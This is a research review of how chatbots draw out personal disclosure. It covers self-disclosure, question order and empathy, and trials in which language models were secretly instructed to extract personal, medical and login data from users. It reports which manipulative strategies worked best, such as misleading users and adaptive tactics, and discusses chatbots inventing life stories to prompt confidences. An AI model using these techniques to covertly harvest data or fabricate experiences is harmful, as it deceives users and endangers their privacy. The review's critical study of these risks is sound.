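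In Park, Park and Seo's *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* (2025), two chatbots asked students the same questions about academic stress, but only one shared worries of its own first. Students described the sources of their stress more concretely to that chatbot. Stress levels assessed from its conversations also agreed more closely with a standard questionnaire (0.94 against 0.86, counting scores within one point as agreement). This is better evidence than a word count because it suggests that the extra detail was accurate. Academic stress is a fairly safe subject, though, and students may still not tell a chatbot about something more sensitive, such as an eating disorder.

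Reciprocity may also be stronger in typed conversation than in speech. Jiang and colleagues propose that people who chat by text perceive a partner's first disclosure as more intimate than they would face to face, and so disclose something more intimate in return. Their theory concerns conversation between people, but if it also holds for chatbots, communicating by text would help them draw out disclosure regardless of how their personality is designed.

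### Invented students and real ones

The most elaborate recent test, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues' *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), comprised two randomised studies with a total of 492 German university students. The students spent about 15 minutes on a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of personal questions and read each other's answers.

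The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance. Half came from six people who had taken part in laboratory sessions. The other half came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer as each of them. The prompt did not ask the model to be open or warm. Participants typed an answer and then read the partner's answer to the same question, sometimes after a delay of a few seconds that was meant to make the exchange seem live.

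In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. They answered eight small-talk or eight "deep-talk" questions, the latter on subjects such as their most treasured memory. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from least to most overlap. The second study used only deep talk and varied the partner's label, so that some participants believed they were dealing with an AI. It combined 164 participants from the first study with 170 new ones. In the table, partial η² is the share of the variation in closeness that a comparison explains after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

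| Comparison | Mean closeness | Partial η² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk, everyone told "human": AI's answers against people's answers | 4.48 against 3.85 | 0.030 | .028 |
| Small talk, everyone told "human": AI's answers against people's answers | 3.82 against 4.33 | 0.018 | .091 |
| Deep talk, both sources combined: told "human" against told "AI" | 4.17 against 3.72 | 0.015 | .028 |

The AI's answers had a modest advantage in deep talk, about 0.36 of a standard deviation. In small talk the human answers did better, though not significantly. The gap between AI and human answers differed significantly between the two kinds of talk (p = .005), so the AI's advantage seems specific to emotional subjects.

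Kleinert and colleagues attribute this advantage to the AI's greater self-disclosure. They measured disclosure with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people, giving a score that is roughly the percentage of such words. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human answers scored 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24). Participants' own answers also scored slightly higher when their partner's did (a correlation of 0.18), and higher with the AI than with the humans (34.8 against 33.3, p = .049).

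This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of disclosure. The experiment used only twelve deep-talk partners, six from each source, and the AI's answers could have differed from the human ones in many other ways, such as polish or cheerfulness. If the AI's answers were also more polished, disclosure would correlate with closeness even if participants were responding to the polish. A better test would have had the model write two versions of each answer, one more revealing than the other.

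The human partners also had more reason to hold back. They wrote their answers in a room with other participants, after the researchers had told them that one of those people would read what they wrote, so they might meet their reader afterwards. PaLM 2 wrote as a fictional student, who could not be embarrassed. Freedom from embarrassment is an advantage of machines, but this comparison may exaggerate how much more they disclose than a human who is safely anonymous.

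The result is even weaker evidence about elicitation, because the main outcome was closeness. Participants who disclosed more did not feel significantly closer to their partner, so closeness is a poor measure of how much someone has revealed. Participants' own disclosure rose by about 1.5 words per hundred, or three words in a typical participant's answers of about 200 words. The software also would not count a bare fact, such as the name of an illness, as disclosure, but it would count "I love my friends" several times.

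The label also had a small effect. People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although their closeness still rose during the conversation. They wrote about 8 per cent less (182 words against 198), which fits the earlier finding that people wrote more to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12". The proportion of self-disclosing words was nearly the same under both labels. These results suggest that people put less effort into talking to an AI but are no more guarded with it.

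The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the data do not quite support this. The second study found no significant interaction between the source of the answers and the label (p = .155), which would be needed to show that the label removes the AI's advantage. A weaker advantage may well remain when the AI's answers are labelled as AI, but this study was too small to detect it.

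All the participants were between 18 and 35, and the researchers excluded anyone in psychotherapy or with mental health difficulties, who may be the people most likely to confide in a chatbot. The model is also long out of date. More importantly, the partner's answers were prepared in advance, so they could not respond to anything a participant wrote. A chatbot that does respond could do considerably better, or worse if it replies clumsily.

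### When disclosing first fails

In Pineda, Mishra and colleagues' *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), 50 people sorted plastic pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made conversation using GPT-4o. For half of them, the robot worked invented experiences into its remarks. Contrary to what reciprocity would predict, these people disclosed less than those whose robot kept mostly to general chat, both by the researchers' coding of what they said (p = .042) and by their own account.

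The kind of disclosure probably explains much of this. The robot often talked about supposed conversations with other people, and one participant stopped confiding in it after concluding that "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker". A human colleague who repeated other people's confidences would put listeners off in the same way, so the experiment may have tested the effect of gossip more than that of openness. Some participants did not regard the robot's stories as self-disclosure, and one complained that it deflected questions about itself.

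Relevance also seems to matter. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a career worry with one of three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The first had no personality, and the second could add brief general remarks such as "I've felt that too". The third played an invented person who had faced a similar worry. The user first described their concern in a short chat, then chose from five characters the system wrote to match it. A computer science student worried about finding work might talk to a graduate who had struggled to get into AI research.

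Among the 170 people included in the analysis, those with the matched character reported the most rapport and found the conversation most relevant to them. The general remarks added little. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may have come from choosing a character, which the other two groups could not do.

They also used a language model to score the depth of disclosure in each message. With the matched character, users disclosed deeply in 62 per cent of their replies to a deep disclosure by the chatbot and in 25 per cent of their replies to its other messages. With the general remarks, the two rates were almost the same (43 and 45 per cent). This looks like strong reciprocity towards the matched character, but the chatbot may have disclosed more when the conversation was already personal, and users might have disclosed deeply then anyway.

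The figures also do not show whether the matched character increased disclosure overall. Users of the plain chatbot, which made no deep disclosures, disclosed deeply in 38 per cent of their replies. Users of the matched character did so in 25 per cent of their replies to its ordinary messages, so their overall rate would exceed 38 per cent only if more than about a third of its messages contained deep disclosures. A character that tells moving stories may concentrate users' disclosures in the replies to those stories without increasing the total.

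### Mild questions first

Themistocleous and colleagues provide the clearest test of question order. They randomly assigned people to receive the same questions from mildest to most invasive, from most invasive to mildest, or in random order. People answered 93.9 per cent of the questions when the mild ones came first, 89.8 per cent when the invasive ones came first, and 91.4 per cent in random order. Starting with the mild questions did significantly better than either alternative, but its advantage over starting with the invasive ones was less than one extra answer out of 18.

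An earlier experiment by Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues, published in 2012, found the opposite. Respondents disclosed more about embarrassing matters when the most intrusive questions came first. The proposed explanation is contrast, since a question about tax seems harmless after one about sexual fantasies. Moon and Themistocleous offer a competing explanation, in which easy questions make people more willing to disclose and a shocking early question makes them wary of later ones.

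The experiments' results may differ because disclosure was measured differently. Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer as a disclosure, so someone who falsely denied a drug habit scored the same as someone who admitted it. A gentle opening could keep people answering without making them more honest, while an intrusive one could make some people refuse to answer but make the others more willing to admit things. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to ask questions whose true answers they already knew.

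Themistocleous and colleagues also conclude that giving reasons for questions works best when the questions become gradually more invasive, but their figures do not support this. They report that this combination significantly outperformed giving reasons with the invasive questions first (p = .006). However, the test statistic they give (t = 1.607 with 91 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p of about .11, and their confidence interval includes zero.

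*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on gradual escalation between human strangers, beginning with a 1997 study by Arthur Aron and colleagues in which answering increasingly personal questions produced closeness that small talk did not. The Fast Friends Procedure comes from that research. In Kleinert's first study, however, people felt about equally close after deep talk and small talk (4.17 and 4.06). Neither line of work tests the effect of a chatbot escalating gradually over several weeks, the approach implied by social penetration theory.

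A chatbot may also raise the emotional intensity of a conversation without being instructed to. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a two-day pilot in which 119 people discussed their relationships with a language model. They found that the model sometimes heightened emotion in this way, and they rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main study. They do not say how often it happened, and heightening emotion is not the same as asking for secrets. Still, the pilot suggests that emotional escalation can be a model's own tendency as well as a technique that someone chooses.

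### Sympathy and follow-up questions

*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites studies in which people disclosed more about themselves to human listeners who were warm and did not judge. The evidence for chatbots is more limited. *Digital Confessions* varied the partner's empathy, but linked reported intimacy directly only to perceived anonymity.

In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified eleven conversational strategies that researchers had tried in health chatbots, including empathy, small talk, humour, self-disclosure and open-ended questions. They pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants to estimate the overall effect of such strategies. Chatbots that used them got better ratings (g = 0.45, where g is a standardised difference similar to d), and their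 users had better psychological outcomes (g = 0.49). The effect on use of the chatbot, a category that includes how much people disclosed, was small and not significant (g = 0.11, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26).

Qin and colleagues' results do not establish that a pleasant manner makes people like a chatbot without making them tell it more. Their average combines all eleven strategies, and it combines disclosure with outcomes such as the intention to use the chatbot again, so a strong effect of one strategy on disclosure could go undetected. Their search also ended in 2023, so most of the chatbots were probably much less capable than current ones.

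The effect of empathy on disclosure has become harder to isolate because language models now express empathy by default. In the career conversations, even the plain chatbot responded with empathy to 91 per cent of users' deep disclosures. An experiment on empathy would have to instruct a modern model to be colder than usual, and people might then disclose less because it seemed rude. The comparison would still help in judging risk because it would measure how much disclosure these systems' usual manner already draws out.

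A conversational format may itself encourage disclosure. Adam and Benlian's *From web forms to chatbots* (2024) reports a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. The experiments compared static requests with conversational ones and varied whether users got information meant to make them reciprocate. Both the conversational style and the information made people more likely to give an email address, partly by changing how much they felt they were dealing with somebody and how much they worried about privacy.

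This seems to contradict the questionnaire experiments, in which people disclosed more to an impersonal form than to an interviewer. The difference may lie in what people were asked to disclose. A sense of company could encourage people to give an email address, which is a nuisance but hardly shameful, while it might discourage them from admitting to drug use. Adam and Benlian's result is good evidence about collecting contact details but much weaker evidence about getting people to reveal secrets.

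Follow-up questions may be the most powerful technique, but they have the least direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues reported that direct questioning accounted for the extra disclosure in text chat between people. In the robot experiment, participants disclosed much more in direct responses to the robot than in unprompted remarks. The robot's invented experiences reduced disclosure mainly in unprompted remarks, and the gap between the two groups was narrower in direct responses. Pineda and colleagues therefore advise designers to draw people out with prompts instead of giving the machine an elaborate life story.

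However, their comparison was not randomised. People say more about themselves when answering "how is your day going?" than when commenting on a pipe fitting, and the researchers counted any direct response to the robot as prompted, whether or not it had asked a question. Isolating the effect of follow-up questions would require two chatbots that begin with the same questions and show the same sympathy, but only one of which asks about vague answers. None of these experiments made that comparison, although a follow-up question of this kind drew out the diagnosis in the promotion example.

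The evidence differs greatly between techniques. Researchers have isolated question order in surveys rather than open conversation, and found effects in both directions. A few chatbot studies have come close to isolating the chatbot's self-disclosure. When relevant, it seems to make people's answers longer or more concrete, but there is little sign so far that it makes them more intimate. Empathy and follow-up questions are usually tested together with other techniques. Most chatbots built to collect personal data also combine techniques, so their success doesn't show which one was responsible.

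### The fiction behind the exchange

Unlike the other techniques, disclosing first requires a chatbot to make something up, because it has no life to disclose. A chatbot can ask about someone's marriage without doing this, but if it describes its own divorce, the story is invented. So were the worries of Park's chatbot and the career troubles of Oh's characters. In Kleinert's first study, participants were also told that the invented students were real.

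It is unclear how much users must believe a chatbot's disclosures for them to encourage disclosure in return. Lee's students knew that they were chatting with a bot, but one still felt responsible for answering seriously because it had given detailed answers. A participant in the robot experiment ignored questions about hobbies and favourite colours because a robot has neither, and found the exchange "very disingenuous". An experiment could give two groups the same story and tell only one that the chatbot had invented it. This would help to show whether people are responding to a risk they think the chatbot has taken or merely copying its behaviour.

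Oh and colleagues warn that invented experiences could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help, especially after trauma or in a mental health crisis. Their study covered only career advice, where they expected the risk of harm to be much lower. A rule against invented experiences would block most disclosure of this kind, but it would still permit Moon's technique of describing a real computer in terms that suggest a feeling.

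Truthful information about other people might achieve part of the same effect. When Themistocleous and colleagues told respondents that more than 90 per cent of others had answered a question, people answered 94.0 per cent of the questions. They answered 91.8 per cent with no such message and 89.4 per cent when the message implied that most others had refused. Compared with no message, only the discouraging message made a clearly significant difference. The researchers invented the percentages in their messages, but a chatbot could quote real ones, such as the share of people who hide an illness from their employer.

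## Experiments with chatbots instructed to collect personal information

Most of the chatbots in the experiments so far were not instructed to gather information for its own sake. In two trials published in 2025, researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions to collect personal information, let people talk to them about other things, and counted what people disclosed.

Xiao Zhan, Juan Carlos Carrillo and colleagues at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València ran the larger trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 502 after excluding those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire that followed. Nearly all of the 502 had used ChatGPT before.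 Participants could talk about anything, and the session took about 20 minutes, including the questionnaire.

Zhan and colleagues wrote four system prompts and ran each on three freely available language models, which made twelve chatbots. They randomly assigned about 42 people to each chatbot. The benign version only chatted. The direct version openly asked for personal information, while the user-benefit version was supposed to help with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal version also helped and asked, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. The system prompts produced all this behaviour without any retraining of the models.

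The researchers counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model that picks out specified facts from text. They gave it 103 categories of personal data, including names, health conditions and credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand. Agreement between the model and the researcher was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which is good enough for comparing groups.

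### Quantity and truthfulness

People disclosed significantly more personal data to each of the three chatbot versions instructed to collect it than to the benign version (p < .001 for each), to which most disclosed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the collecting versions elicited the disclosures, because similar people shared much less in an ordinary chat.

The experiment is weaker evidence of conversational skill. The benign chatbot hardly asked for personal data in 85 per cent of its conversations, so much of the difference in disclosure may arise simply because people answer questions when asked. The details people disclosed were also mostly mild. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title, and less often health conditions and income. Prolific already held several of these facts about them.

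In the trial, the direct and user-benefit chatbots both collected significantly more personal information than the reciprocal version did (p < .001), though the reciprocal version did better on trust and truthfulness. King's College London nevertheless announced that the reciprocal chatbots "emerged as the most effective", and the paper's abstract makes a similar claim.

| Version | Amount of personal data | Share of the 40 people confirmed to have given false data | Trust |
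|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | 7.5% | Used here as the reference |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | 10% | Not significantly different from benign |
| User-benefit | More than reciprocal | 42.5% | Lower than benign |
| Direct | About the same as user-benefit | 40% | Lower than benign and reciprocal |

The figures for false data come from a check against Prolific's records. After the conversation, the questionnaire asked people whether they had given the chatbot fake information. Zhan and colleagues randomly selected 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they had not, then looked for details that Prolific also held, such as age or employment. They could check 41 people in the first group, and 40 of them had given false data. They could check 20 in the second group, and 17 of them had given true data. Most of the people they could check had therefore answered the question truthfully.

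The table probably exaggerates the honesty of people who talked to the benign chatbot, because they disclosed little and so left less to check. The same may be true of the reciprocal version to a lesser degree. However, the questionnaire supports the same conclusion without depending on Prolific's records. People reported giving significantly more fake and incomplete data to the direct and user-benefit versions than to the other two.

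Which version works best for someone collecting data depends on what they want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a direct chatbot gets ten details from each person, four of them false, while a reciprocal one gets seven, one of them false. Both obtain six true details, but 86 per cent of the reciprocal chatbot's details are true, compared with 60 per cent of the direct one's. A fraudster who needs a convincing story should care a lot about accuracy, since one wrong detail could expose the fraud. It is unknown which version actually obtained more true information, because the check established only that a person had lied about something, not what fraction of their details was false.

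Participants seem to have given false answers to protect themselves. Those who talked to the direct and user-benefit versions were more likely to think the chatbot asked for too much, that its questions were irrelevant or unjustified, and that the conversation put their privacy at risk. Many kept talking anyway, but some invented answers, even about facts Prolific already held, which suggests they were wary of the chatbot rather than the researchers.

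Zhan and colleagues expected the user-benefit version to collect the most data, on the theory that people trade privacy for help. It did no better than the direct version, but this is a poor test of the theory because the two versions often behaved alike. In 54 per cent of cases, the direct version helped users before asking for data, without being instructed to.

The reciprocal version's manner seems to have made its questions more acceptable. One participant did not mind them because the chatbot asked in a "polite and kind manner", and others compared it to a friend. A few disliked its stories about other people, which they called "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", just as some participants disliked the robot's invented experiences. One participant replied to a question with "You don't need it. You're just an AI". Nobody complained about the supportive tone. But because the reciprocal version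 combined sympathy, stories and reassurance, the trial cannot show which of these led participants to trust it.

It is less clear why the reciprocal version collected less. Coders found no significant difference in how often the three collecting versions asked for personal data. Its sympathy and stories may have moved the conversation towards feelings, which a list of 103 kinds of data mostly leaves out. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice and ended up telling it that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the relationship. Software that counts details also counts someone's age, though few people would consider that as intimate as a quarrel with their mother. Zhan and colleagues measured the breadth of disclosure but did not rate its depth, so the reciprocal version may have obtained fewer but more intimate disclosures.

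### The form and the "12.5 times" claim

Zhan and colleagues also compared their chatbots with an ordinary form. They recruited 50 more people, told them they were about to use a chatbot, and invited them to enter personal details on the form for a more personalised experience. Twelve of the 50 (24 per cent) provided any. Among people who used the largest model, 97.5 per cent of the user-benefit group and 93 per cent of the reciprocal group disclosed something.

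This comparison exaggerates the chatbots' advantage. The researchers chose the two most successful of their twelve groups, and they recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people at random. More importantly, people could skip the form with one click and lose nothing, whereas talking to the chatbot was the task itself, so they had to sidestep questions repeatedly to avoid disclosure. This difficulty may well be a real advantage of conversation for collecting data, but it has little to do with persuasion.

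The researchers also report that people answered 84 and 88 per cent of the two chatbots' requests for personal data, compared with 6 per cent for the form. But the form's figure is a different measure, the share of people who filled in every field, so someone who left only one field blank counted as a failure. All three people who completed the whole form gave false information, as did one of the nine who completed part of it. The form therefore did badly on truthfulness as well, though with only 12 people this is weak evidence.

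The difference in detail is more convincing. The form invited people to add anything else that might help, but only three did, with remarks such as "I like country music". More than 90 per cent of people in the two chatbot groups disclosed something beyond the form's fixed fields, such as their living arrangements, family or health problems. Unlike a form, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, such as how a couple met after someone mentions their honeymoon.

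The trial's best-known figure is harder to interpret. King's College London announced that malicious chatbots could lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but did not name the comparison. The figure does not appear in the text of the paper by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) or in the text of their USENIX Security Symposium slides. The comparison is most likely with the benign chatbot, but people told that chatbot so little that any ratio to it would be large. Increases from 0.8 to 10 details per person and from 4 to 50 are both 12.5-fold, but the second would be much more alarming.

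"Up to" also suggests that the 12.5-fold figure describes whichever chatbot collected the most information. If so, it probably refers to a direct or user-benefit version, and some of the extra information was false. Readers of the announcement might easily but wrongly attribute the increase to the reciprocal version. Because it is unclear what the figure compares, it is better not to use it as an estimate of how strong the capability is.

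### Larger models

The three models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 70 billion. Llama 3 70B collected significantly more personal information than either Llama 3 8B (p = .04) or Mistral (p = .0005). Comparing the two Llama models is the better test of size because they belong to the same family, but that evidence is only moderately strong.

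Mistral seems to have done poorly mostly because it didn't follow instructions. It usually asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then gradually shifted to just answering the user's questions. The small Llama model continued to ask for personal data about as often as the large one, but its replies were duller. When one person described the beaches of their home region, the small model replied that it was glad they enjoyed them and asked what they did for a living. The large model responded more fully to what people said and often asked several questions at once.

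People who talked to the large model, which asked more questions, were more likely to think it asked for too much, and some told it to ask one thing at a time. Yet they did not rate it as significantly riskier or less trustworthy. The trial can't separate the effect of better conversation from the effect of more questions. A model that asked fewer questions at once might have annoyed people less, but it might also have collected less information.

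### A chatbot that adapts to the user

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which tested whether a chatbot could obtain a particular kind of information without seeming intrusive. The trial recruited 84 people in China in November 2024, with an average age of about 24. Each person held nine conversations about study, work and everyday life, and ended each one when they felt the chatbot had answered their question.

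Some chatbots sought a specific type of information, such as financial, medical or login details, and others sought any personal information. The researchers tested four approaches: moving gradually towards a sensitive subject, saying something inaccurate that the user might correct, appealing to what other people do, and misleading the user. In four conditions the chatbot used one approach throughout, and in a fifth it picked among them at random. In the "dynamic" condition, it chose an approach based on a language model's estimate of the user's state. A baseline chatbot had the same hidden aim and also tried not to seem intrusive, but used none of the four approaches.

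| Condition | Conversations that obtained the targeted type of information |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | 73.3% |
| Misleading the user | 63.3% |
| Random choice of approach | 56.8% |
| Appealing to what others do | 53.5% |
| Moving gradually | 49.5% |
| Inviting correction | 46.2% |
| Baseline | 20.2% or 32.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report two success rates for the baseline, 20.2 and 32.7 per cent, and do not explain the difference. Their headline result, an increase of 205 per cent, compares the lower rate with an average of 61.7 per cent across the manipulative conditions. They use the higher rate when they compare individual conditions, and against that rate the same average would be an increase of 89 per cent. The two rates may come from averaging the conversations in different ways, but readers cannot tell which comparison is fairer.

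Another pair of figures is inconsistent. Chatbots that appealed to what others do reportedly succeeded in 53.5 per cent of conversations but obtained an average of 0.31 targeted details per conversation. If 53.5 per cent of conversations produced at least one targeted detail, the average must be at least 0.535. At least one of these numbers is wrong or measures something other than its description suggests.

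The ranking of the conditions is even less certain than the overall increase. The trial had seven conditions, each with a targeted and an untargeted version, so its 84 participants were split into groups of about six. Participants' disclosure rates varied about eightfold, so one unusually open person could raise a group's result considerably. The dynamic chatbot did better than the one that chose at random, but with groups this small, that is little evidence that adapting to the user helps.

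Holding nine conversations with each person makes the measurement of that person more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of independent participants. If the researchers divided participants equally, 42 people took part in the targeted conversations. A test of the seven conditions that treated each person as one observation would have 35 degrees of freedom for error, or roughly 35 independent pieces of information about how much people vary. Zhang and colleagues report 244, which suggests that they treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. Doing so makes results look more certain than they are.

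Success also depended heavily on the type of information. Chatbots instructed to collect information about lifestyle and behaviour obtained it in 98 per cent of conversations, but people also disclosed it in at least 76 per cent of conversations that targeted something else, so targeting explains little of that success rate. Medical information is a better test of targeting because it came up in only 20 per cent of conversations that did not target it, compared with 55 per cent of those that did. For authenticating information, such as identity numbers and passwords, the rates were zero and 44 per cent.

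Zhang and colleagues counted what people typed without verifying it, to protect their anonymity, so it is unclear whether the details in the last result were real. The result would be alarming if they were. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, which is some evidence that the details were real. However, the King's College trial found that people often invent answers when they consider a chatbot's questions excessive, and a request for an identity number during a chat about coursework could easily seem excessive. The success rates therefore show the share of conversations in which people gave an answer, whether or not it was true.

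In one conversation, a student who wanted help revising for exams gave the chatbot a phone number after it offered to send reminders. In another, someone organising project files refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot dropped the request and went back to the files. A fixed rule may protect people better than judging each request on its merits, because a good excuse for asking doesn't change the rule. Zhang and colleagues made a similar observation, but one refusal cannot establish that fixed rules work better.

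Conversations about everyday life produced the fewest targeted details, although the subject seems the most personal. They averaged 0.54, compared with 0.89 for study and 0.76 for work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work lead more naturally to topics such as finances and achievements. If so, how well a question fits the conversation may matter more than how personal the conversation already is.

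They also claim that their method works equally well with three models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. But they varied the model only for the planning behind each reply, such as estimating the user's state, and GPT-4o wrote everything participants read. The trial is therefore not evidence that a small model could hold these conversations as well as a large one, and it does not contradict the size effect that Zhan and colleagues found.

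### What users noticed

The results of the two trials seem to conflict on whether people notice that a chatbot is collecting information. In the King's College trial, people complained that the direct and user-benefit versions asked too many questions. The Tsinghua researchers concluded that users "failed to detect the manipulation" and considered the manipulative chatbots more trustworthy. They contrast this with the earlier trial but overlook its reciprocal version, which people trusted about as much as the benign one.

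The Tsinghua claim is also stronger than its evidence. In the targeted conversations, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .15 and .30), although Zhang and colleagues describe the differences on all measures as significant. In the untargeted conversations, people trusted the dynamic chatbot more than the baseline, but the baseline was also covertly collecting information, so the trial lacked an honest chatbot for comparison. The researchers inferred from comments and from ratings of qualities such as trust and effort that people had not detected the manipulation. They do not report asking participants directly whether they suspected a hidden aim.

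The comments suggest that participants noticed the behaviour but did not guess its purpose. Many complained that some chatbots wandered off the subject. One participant thought a chatbot asked for more information so it could help better, which is what a well-designed assistant often does. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. That person may have been reluctant but answered out of politeness, which would fit the "computers are social actors" account.

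People who notice that a chatbot is asking too much may still disclose more to it, though less truthfully. The King's College participants who found the direct version intrusive gave it more data than others gave the reciprocal version, but more of that data was false.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people saw manipulative chatbot replies beside neutral ones in 11 scenarios and spotted the manipulation in 83 per cent of cases. They recognised simulated emotional or sexual intimacy 91 per cent of the time but excessive flattery only half the time, which suggests that a pleasant manner can hide manipulation even when people have a neutral reply for comparison. Manipulation is probably harder to recognise in an ordinary conversation, where there is no neutral reply.

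### Later studies

All the models in both trials were old by the end of 2026. More capable models might follow hidden instructions more consistently and ask better questions, or they might refuse such instructions more often. Zhan and colleagues compared their models with GPT-4o on invented prompts and found similar replies, but they compared only text, without participants, and GPT-4o is now old as well. The later studies closest to these trials each differ from them in an important aspect of design.

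The largest experiment that counted disclosures is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the chatbots were not instructed to collect information. In the main study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, one received a profile based on a questionnaire, and one received no information about the user. Software counted disclosures of facts, experiences, feelings and opinions.

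Disclosures increased over the five days in all three groups, and they increased faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (p = .011). People averaged 3.34 disclosures per daily session with the chatbot that had memory and 3.04 with the one that knew nothing about them. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .052). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is tentative evidence that memory slightly increases disclosure, though it fits social penetration theory.

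However, people in the three groups reported disclosing similar amounts. Either they did not notice the small increase, or the software counted things that they did not consider disclosures. An ordinary design feature increased disclosures by about a tenth in this study, whereas a hidden instruction to ask for data increased them from almost none to many in the King's College trial. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different categories to count disclosures.

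People can also disclose more than necessary when they know a chatbot is collecting their information. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had 188 people talk to a chatbot, knowing that it was interviewing them for research about using AI in job interviews. The chatbot had instructions to ask for concrete personal stories, and people gave identifying details that the research did not need. Some participants could edit their answers afterwards, either unaided or with an AI tool that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording, such as "young adult" instead of an exact age.

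The AI tool significantly reduced identifying details without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. When people edited without help, they sometimes added identifying details instead. Participants felt about equally in control of their privacy whichever version they used. These results suggest that people often give away identifying details because they don't notice them, and that they will remove them once alerted. The results don't show that the tool would work against a covert collector, who has no reason to offer it and would already have the unedited answers.

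*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is closer to the covert trials. Its 1,035 participants talked to chatbots with hidden incentives, one of which was to extract data and erode privacy. But it measured how much people's beliefs changed, not whether the data-seeking chatbots obtained more data. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) had language models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations. Studying scams on this scale with people would be impractical and often unethical, but a simulated victim has no real secret to protect, and its willingness to answer may reflect its training rather than how people behave.

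### The ethics of hiding the purpose

Researchers in both covert trials withheld the purpose from participants, with the approval of university ethics boards. Zhan and colleagues told people only that the study concerned their experience of using a chatbot. If participants had known that it was about collecting their data, they would probably have been more guarded, and the trial would have measured how people behave when they are suspicious of a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the full purpose and why they had withheld it, and let people withdraw themselves and their data without penalty.

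Zhang and colleagues did much the same, but warned participants beforehand that talking to chatbots might disclose private information. The warning made their consent somewhat better informed and may also have made them more careful. No participant explicitly asked the researchers to delete their data. They may not have minded, but some may have typed nothing true or wanted to leave after 50 minutes.

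The right to withdraw protects participants only if the researchers still control the data. For this reason, the King's College team ran its models on university computers and did not test commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, under terms that excluded the data from training. They also replaced personal details using automatic tools, including Microsoft's Presidio. When Zhan and colleagues tested Presidio on their own conversations, its agreement with a human coder was only 0.32, compared with 0.82 for NuExtract. That result may not apply to the Tsinghua conversations, which were in Chinese and also went through a second tool, but software of this kind can miss a lot.

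Removing names and addresses may not be enough to anonymise a conversation. Zhan and colleagues had participants' permission to publish anonymised conversations but decided against it. They give the example of someone who mentions the year of their doctorate, a promotion, a popular online course and a later move into industry. A reader could identify that person from the sequence of dates alone. The decision protects participants but prevents other researchers from rating how intimate the disclosures were. Such ratings would help settle whether the reciprocal version obtained less information or just a different kind.

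Explaining the study to participants afterwards also does not help the people they talked about. The mother who opposed her child's relationship never agreed to take part and cannot withdraw. Researchers could reduce this problem by deleting details about other people before analysis, but those details are often a large part of an intimate disclosure.

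## Evidence from real conversations, surveys and interviews

In the trials so far, people talked to chatbots that researchers had chosen or built. Records of ordinary use are less artificial because people wrote the messages for their own reasons, often without knowing that researchers would read them. These records are good evidence of how much people tell chatbots but much weaker evidence of why.

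### Public collections of chats

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count personal details in real chats. The researchers drew 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by people who got free access in return for sharing what they typed. A commercial tool detected identifying information, such as names and addresses, in more than 70 per cent of queries. Almost 15 per cent touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

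The 70 per cent figure is a poor estimate of self-disclosure. The detector mostly found names of people and organisations, and some of the people may have been characters in stories users requested. It also mistook fragments of computer code for web addresses. The sensitive-subject label is a poor measure of self-disclosure too, because someone who asks the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia has raised a sensitive subject without revealing anything definite about themselves.

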